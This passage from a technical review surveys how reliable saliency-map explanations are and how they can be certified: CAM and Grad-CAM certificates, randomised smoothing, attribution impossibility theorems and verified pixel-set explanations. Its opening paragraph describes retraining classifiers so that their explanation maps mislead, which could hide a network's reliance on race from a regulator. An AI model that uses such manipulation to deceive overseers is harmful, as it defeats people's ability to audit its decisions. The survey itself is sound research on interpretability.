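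In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained ImageNet classifiers so that, on unaltered images, their Grad-CAM and LRP maps highlighted the frame of the picture or the wrong object. Top-1 accuracy fell by only about 2% and top-5 accuracy by about 1%. The effect held across the whole validation set, and retraining against one explanation method often fooled others too. Heo and colleagues worry that a developer could use this technique to hide a network's reliance on race from a regulator.

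The retrained network kept its accuracy, which it would hardly have done if it really relied on picture frames. Its new map is therefore probably wrong, although it could in principle be right because retraining changed the network. The weight-randomisation test gives no protection against misleading maps of this kind, because Grad-CAM passes it. The certificates below give none either, because they apply to a fixed network and cover only changes to the image.

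### A certificate for the original CAM map

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) proves that the $k$ highest cells of a CAM map stay the same when every pixel changes by at most $\delta$. An existing verification tool computes a lower and an upper bound for each activation in the last convolutional layer. CAM adds up these activations with fixed weights, so their bounds give bounds on each cell of the map. If the lowest possible value among the top $k$ cells is at least as high as the highest possible value among the others, the top $k$ can't change. A search then finds the largest $\delta$ for which this condition holds.

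For example, suppose three cells have values 5, 4 and 1, and $k$ is 2. If each value can move by at most 1, the second cell stays at 3 or above and the third at 2 or below, so the top two cells are certain to stay the same. If each can move by 2, the second might fall to 2 while the third rises to 3, so the top two are no longer guaranteed. A wide gap between the $k$th cell and the next therefore makes a map easier to certify, and Gu and colleagues suggest considering this gap when choosing $k$.

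Gu and colleagues tested the method on a network with four convolutional layers that recognises traffic signs in images 48 pixels wide. For one "no entry" sign, the proof showed that the top 15 cells would remain the top 15 if no pixel value changed by more than 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so no other 8-bit image lies within the certified range. Across two types of sign, excluding a few images with much larger ratios, the smallest change with which an attack altered the top cells was typically about five times the certified one. The true limit lies between the two. Each image took about a minute, and Gu and colleagues say the method works well only on small networks.

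They leave Grad-CAM to later work. But on any network where CAM applies, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to scale, before the ReLU. The certificate therefore also holds for the last-layer Grad-CAM map for the same class, as long as the lower bounds of the top $k$ cells are positive.

### Certifying single pixels with random noise

Randomised smoothing samples the network's behaviour on noisy copies of the image and uses the samples to prove something about the typical result, without computing bounds through the network. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) applied it to a variant of SmoothGrad and guaranteed a minimum overlap between the top pixels of the original map and those of the map for an altered image. This gives one number for the whole image. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues give a guarantee for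 each pixel.

1. Choose a percentage $K$. In any map, label the highest $K$% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
2. Make 100 copies of the image, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Compute the map and its labels for each copy.
3. For each pixel, keep a label if the samples show that it recurs with probability above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise abstain.

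A pixel labelled 1 in 99 of the 100 copies keeps its label if $\tau$ is 0.75, while one labelled 1 in 60 copies gets no label. The kept labels hold for every change to the image whose size is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where size means the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\tau = 0.75$ it is about 0.674, so a $\sigma$ of 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.17. The default setting, with a $\sigma$ of 0.15, gives 0.10. Because the procedure estimates probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with a confidence of 99.9%.

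The formula comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. Changing the image by a distance $d$ shifts the cloud by $d$, but most of the two clouds still coincide. If a label has probability $p$ before the change, its probability afterwards is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

With $p = 0.75$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $d = 0.10$, this is about 0.61. At $d = R$ it falls to 0.5, and beyond that the other label could become more common.

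The guarantee is only that the more common label stays the same. The paper's theorem is worded more strongly, as if the whole procedure would return the same output for the altered image. In the example, the probability can fall to 0.61, which is below $\tau$, so a second run could abstain on that pixel. Only a sampling error could make it return the opposite label.

A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more samples. At $\tau = 0.95$, the share of certified pixels dropped to zero for every method because 100 copies were too few. A label with a true probability of 0.95 appears in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, and 99.9% confidence allows only a 0.1% chance of error. So even perfect agreement can't establish that the probability is above 0.95.

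If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.17 covers a change of one brightness level in about 1,900 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image, or a change of 43 levels in a single value. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 levels, so the procedure uses very grainy images to prove a guarantee about mostly invisible changes.

### Grad-CAM and LayerCAM among twelve methods

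Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks (three ResNets, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16). They measured the share of pixels that received a label. They also tested localisation on grids of four photographs, as Rao and colleagues did, and scored it by the share of pixels certified as important that lay in the correct tile.

At the final layer of ResNet-18, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ had more certified pixels than the other class activation methods. But as the radius grew, their certified pixels fell in the right tile less often than chance, and only CAM and Grad-CAM stayed above chance. With $K$ at 10%, CAM and Grad-CAM were almost perfect at finding the right tile. At the final layer, Grad-CAM localised best on every network except the transformer.

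LayerCAM's high stability and poor localisation fit the weight-randomisation results on brain scans, where its map hardly changed when the classifier head was randomised. A map that depends little on the class changes less when noise disturbs the evidence for that class.

The localisation score also depends on $K$. One tile of four covers 25% of the image. If $K$ is 50%, the pixels labelled important cover twice that area, so even a perfect map can place at most half of them in the right tile, unless the procedure abstains on many of the pixels outside it. This explains part of the improvement at lower $K$.

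Nearly all methods were more stable at the final layer than at the input. At the input, the class activation methods did worse than chance at finding the right tile. They also had few certified pixels on ViT-B/16, even at its final layer. Across all settings, LRP and RISE, which scores regions by covering the image with random masks, had the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. The difference between layers suggests that refining a Grad-CAM map makes it less stable, since a finer map has more detail for noise to disturb.

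### What a stable label proves

The procedure treats the explanation method as a black box that turns an image into scores. It could therefore certify a plain Grad-CAM map or one that is fused from several layers, averaged over rotated copies or fitted to image edges. Anani and colleagues tested methods only at the input or the final layer, so we can't tell from their results how many pixels of a fused LayerCAM map would get a label. Certification could also require a lot of computation. With Fusion-CAM, 100 copies would take seven minutes, and certifying an Augmented Grad-CAM map, which combines 100 versions of the image, would take 10,000 forward and backward passes.

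The certificate covers the smoothed map of labels, and the original heatmap can disagree with it. If a pixel is in the top 10% for the clean photograph but for only one of the 100 noisy copies, the procedure would certify it as unimportant even though the original heatmap highlights it. The labels also discard the heatmap's values, so a certified map can't show how much more one important pixel matters than another. As with SmoothGrad, the result describes the network's behaviour around an image more than its decision on that image.

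A label can also be stable without depending on the network. A program that ignores the network and always highlights the centre of the picture would return the same labels for every noisy copy, so all of its pixels would be certified for any $\sigma$.

Something close to this happened in the experiment at the final layer of the ResNets and VGG-11, where the plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced almost constant, grid-like patterns. These maps had the highest shares of certified pixels but located the right tile no better than chance. Deleting their certified pixels still made the network's confidence fall steeply, which Anani and colleagues attribute to damage from the grid pattern itself. The maps therefore did well on stability and one test of faithfulness while containing almost no information about where the evidence was.

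### Adding up to the score, or staying constant with the weights

A map would be easier to make stable if it depended only on how the network weighs the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret, who developed FullGrad, prove that this property conflicts with completeness.

Within one linear piece, a ReLU network computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for an image $x$, where $w$ contains a weight for each pixel and $b$ is a constant. A saliency map is weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on $w$ and $b$ within each piece, so it stays the same as the image varies there. A map is complete, in a broad sense, if the score can be worked out from the map and the image together. In general, no saliency map for piecewise-linear networks has both properties.

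An image with $D$ pixels has a map with $D$ values, but each linear piece of a piecewise linear network has $D + 1$ parameters, $D$ weights and a constant, so some different pieces must share a map. Take an image with one pixel of value 3 and two networks that compute $2x$ and $2x + 5$ near it. The gradient map is 2 for both, but the scores are 6 and 11, so the map and the image don't determine the score. Using the score as the map would fix this, but the map would then change whenever the pixel did.

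(The count needs a mild condition that the proof leaves out, for example that the map varies continuously with the weights and the constant. Without it, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost with integrated gradients, which is complete. Their function of two pixels is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both values are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a black baseline, the method gives these results:

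| Image | Score | Integrated gradients | Weights at this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

All three images lie on the same linear piece, where the first pixel has three times the weight of the second. Yet the map ranks the second pixel higher for the first image, ties the two pixels for the second image, and ranks the first pixel higher for the third image. The rankings differ because the path from black to each image runs through the other linear piece for a different share of its length.

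The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, because the weights and the image then determine the score. It also disappears if the model is fully linear, or if the image and the baseline lie on the same linear piece. FullGrad's complete set of gradients, including the biases, has both properties, but Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the FullGrad heatmap cannot have both.

### One attribution for three different behaviours

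In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) conclude that, for a large family of methods, using an attribution to infer how the network would respond to a changed input may be no better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the pixels add up to the score minus the average score over a chosen set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

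There are two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, a small interval around the pixel's current value. Second, for each behavior under consideration, the family of possible models must include one that behaves that way inside the range and continues piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

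A one-pixel image with value 2 and a baseline of 0 shows the difficulty. The user wants to know how the score changes if the pixel gets slightly brighter.

| Score | At 0 | At 2 | Effect of a small increase at 2 | Complete attribution | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | rises | 1 | 2 |
| $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| $2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | falls | 1 | -2 |

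The score goes from 0 to 1, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every row, and the user can't tell the three cases apart. Linearity extends the example to images with many pixels, since a pixel with its own separate function must get the same value as it would alone.

For the general result, suppose that a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly accepts the first behaviour, for the worst model that has it. Sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

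$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each and reaches this limit, so no rule can do better.

This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small images. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. On images, SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) were all close to random guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on tables of data. However, single pixels are a hard case, and people usually read a heatmap as a claim about a whole region.

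They recommend stating the question exactly and then running the network to answer it. In their example, a user asks whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Which refined maps the theorems cover

The proposition by Srinivas and Fleuret applies to any saliency map, so every refinement of Grad-CAM lacks at least one of the two properties unless one of the exceptions holds. Many lack both. A Grad-CAM map changes with the activations inside a linear piece, and its values generally don't add up to the score.

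Few refinements meet the conditions of the second theorem. HiResCAM's signed map at the last layer is complete and linear, with zero activations as the baseline. But under the conditions of HiResCAM's proof, the score is a linear function of that layer's activations, so the family of models isn't rich enough for the theorem to apply. Exact Shapley values for cells, which Cai's ShapleyCAM approximates, would meet the conditions at a layer followed by several nonlinear ones. ShapleyCAM itself averages its weights over each channel, which breaks completeness. Most other refinements lose completeness because they use a single weight per channel, a ReLU or rescaling.

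A method can fall outside the theorem and still not be useful. In the table, gradient times input distinguishes the three cases because the question concerns a very small change. But applying the usual ReLU turns 2, 0 and -2 into 2, 0 and 0, so the user can no longer tell a pixel that lowers the score from one with no local effect.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to give similar attributions. Maps from two such methods may therefore agree because the methods share axioms, so their agreement is weak evidence that either map is right.

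*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually do, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to the network and stable across retraining. A version of the result has been checked in the proof language Lean. If one trained network relies on the left pixel of a nearly identical pair and an equally accurate one relies on the right, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them.

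### Proving that a set of pixels is enough

Verified explanations give up the idea of a score for each pixel. They name a set of pixels and prove that it is enough to fix the prediction. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, call such a set an abductive explanation. For an image $x$, a set of pixels $E$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the statement is that

$$\mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

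for every image $x'$ that has the same values as $x$ on $E$ and differs by at most $\varepsilon$ at every other pixel. The set of all pixels always qualifies, so the aim is to find a small one. A set is minimal if removing any single pixel from it breaks the guarantee.

Minimal sets aren't unique. Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever it detects a head, or a paw together with a tail, and the allowed changes are large enough to hide any of these. In a photograph that shows all three, the head alone is a minimal set, and so are the paw and tail together. A user who sees only the second set might conclude that the network ignores heads.

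The basic algorithm goes through the pixels one at a time. It lets each new pixel vary together with all those already freed, and runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the class can't change. If the proof succeeds, the pixel is freed; otherwise it stays in the explanation. Checking pixels separately isn't enough to free them together. If a network needs at least one eye to be visible, either eye can vary while the other stays fixed, but hiding both changes the class.

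*VeriX* (2022) applied this approach to handwritten digits, traffic signs and images for aircraft taxiing, with a limit of 300 seconds per check. Some of its explanations look unlike a heatmap. For signs with irregular dark shapes on white, such as "road work", the essential pixels were in the white background. For digits, many were scattered over the empty area around the stroke, because the absence of white there rules out other digits. A map fitted to the edges of the object would leave out all of these background pixels.

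### Network sizes and running times

Verification is slow because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could find provably minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On a network with 20 ReLUs, a pixel-by-pixel search took 183 seconds per digit, and a search that frees pixels in batches took 65. The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, was up to 13 times as fast as these searches on that network, and up to 16 times as fast on one with 100 ReLUs. It reuses work from earlier checks and looks for counterexamples near the last one it tried. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that VeriX's running time on digits grew moderately with the number of layers.

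On larger networks, many checks run out of time. The standard method then puts the undecided pixel into the explanation, where it looks the same as a pixel that matters. De Palma and colleagues instead sort the pixels into three groups: those that are provably free, those that are undecided, and those for which the verifier found an actual change of class once they could vary along with the free and undecided ones. Their method proves that the class stays the same as long as the undecided and class-changing pixels keep their values and each free pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

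The table compares the two definitions on two convolutional networks, one with 24,600 ReLUs and the other with 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million weights. Both comparisons use FaVeX with a limit of 60 seconds per check.

| ReLUs | Images | Definition | Size of explanation | Found to change the class | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits | standard | 248 | 0 | 45 |
| 24,600 | Digits | three groups | 255 | 160 | 10 |
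| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | standard | 461 | 0 | 150 |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | three groups | 462 | 210 | 19 |
| 230,000 | Digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 239 |
| 230,000 | Digits | three groups | 457 | 207 | 74 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | standard | 731 | 0 | 425 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | three groups | 733 | 467 | 109 |

The new definition is much faster and identifies pixels that can change the class, while the standard one found none in up to seven hours. But the explanations are large, covering more than half of a digit's 784 pixels on the larger network. The averages also come from only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger. The first layer of VGG-16 alone has about 3.2 million ReLUs, 14 times as many as the entire larger network.

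Boumazouza and colleagues gain speed by using looser bounds, which they compute on graphics processors. Suppose the bounds show that "dog" leads its closest rival by at least 5, and that changing each of five pixels could reduce the lead by at most 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The method can free the first three together, because their worst effects add up to 4. It can't also free the fourth, which would bring the total to 7. This avoids the problem with the two eyes, because the bounds hold when all the pixels vary at once. The method also produced the first explanations of this type for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Loose bounds can leave unnecessary pixels in the set, but any set they certify is sufficient for the real network.

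"Sufficient" refers only to changes of at most $\varepsilon$. For the digits in the table, $\varepsilon$ was 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, so erasing a pixel outside the explanation might still change the network's answer. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, a robust network keeps its answer even when every pixel varies, so the empty set is a valid explanation, although the network used something in the picture.

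Heatmaps could still help with these proofs. The order in which the algorithm tries the pixels affects how small the final set is, and a Grad-CAM map could supply a good order, with the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map were wrong, the explanation might be larger than necessary, but the verifier would still have proved it sufficient. For a small enough network, one could also fix the region that a refined map highlights, let the other pixels vary and use the verifier to check whether the class can change. This takes a single check instead of hundreds.
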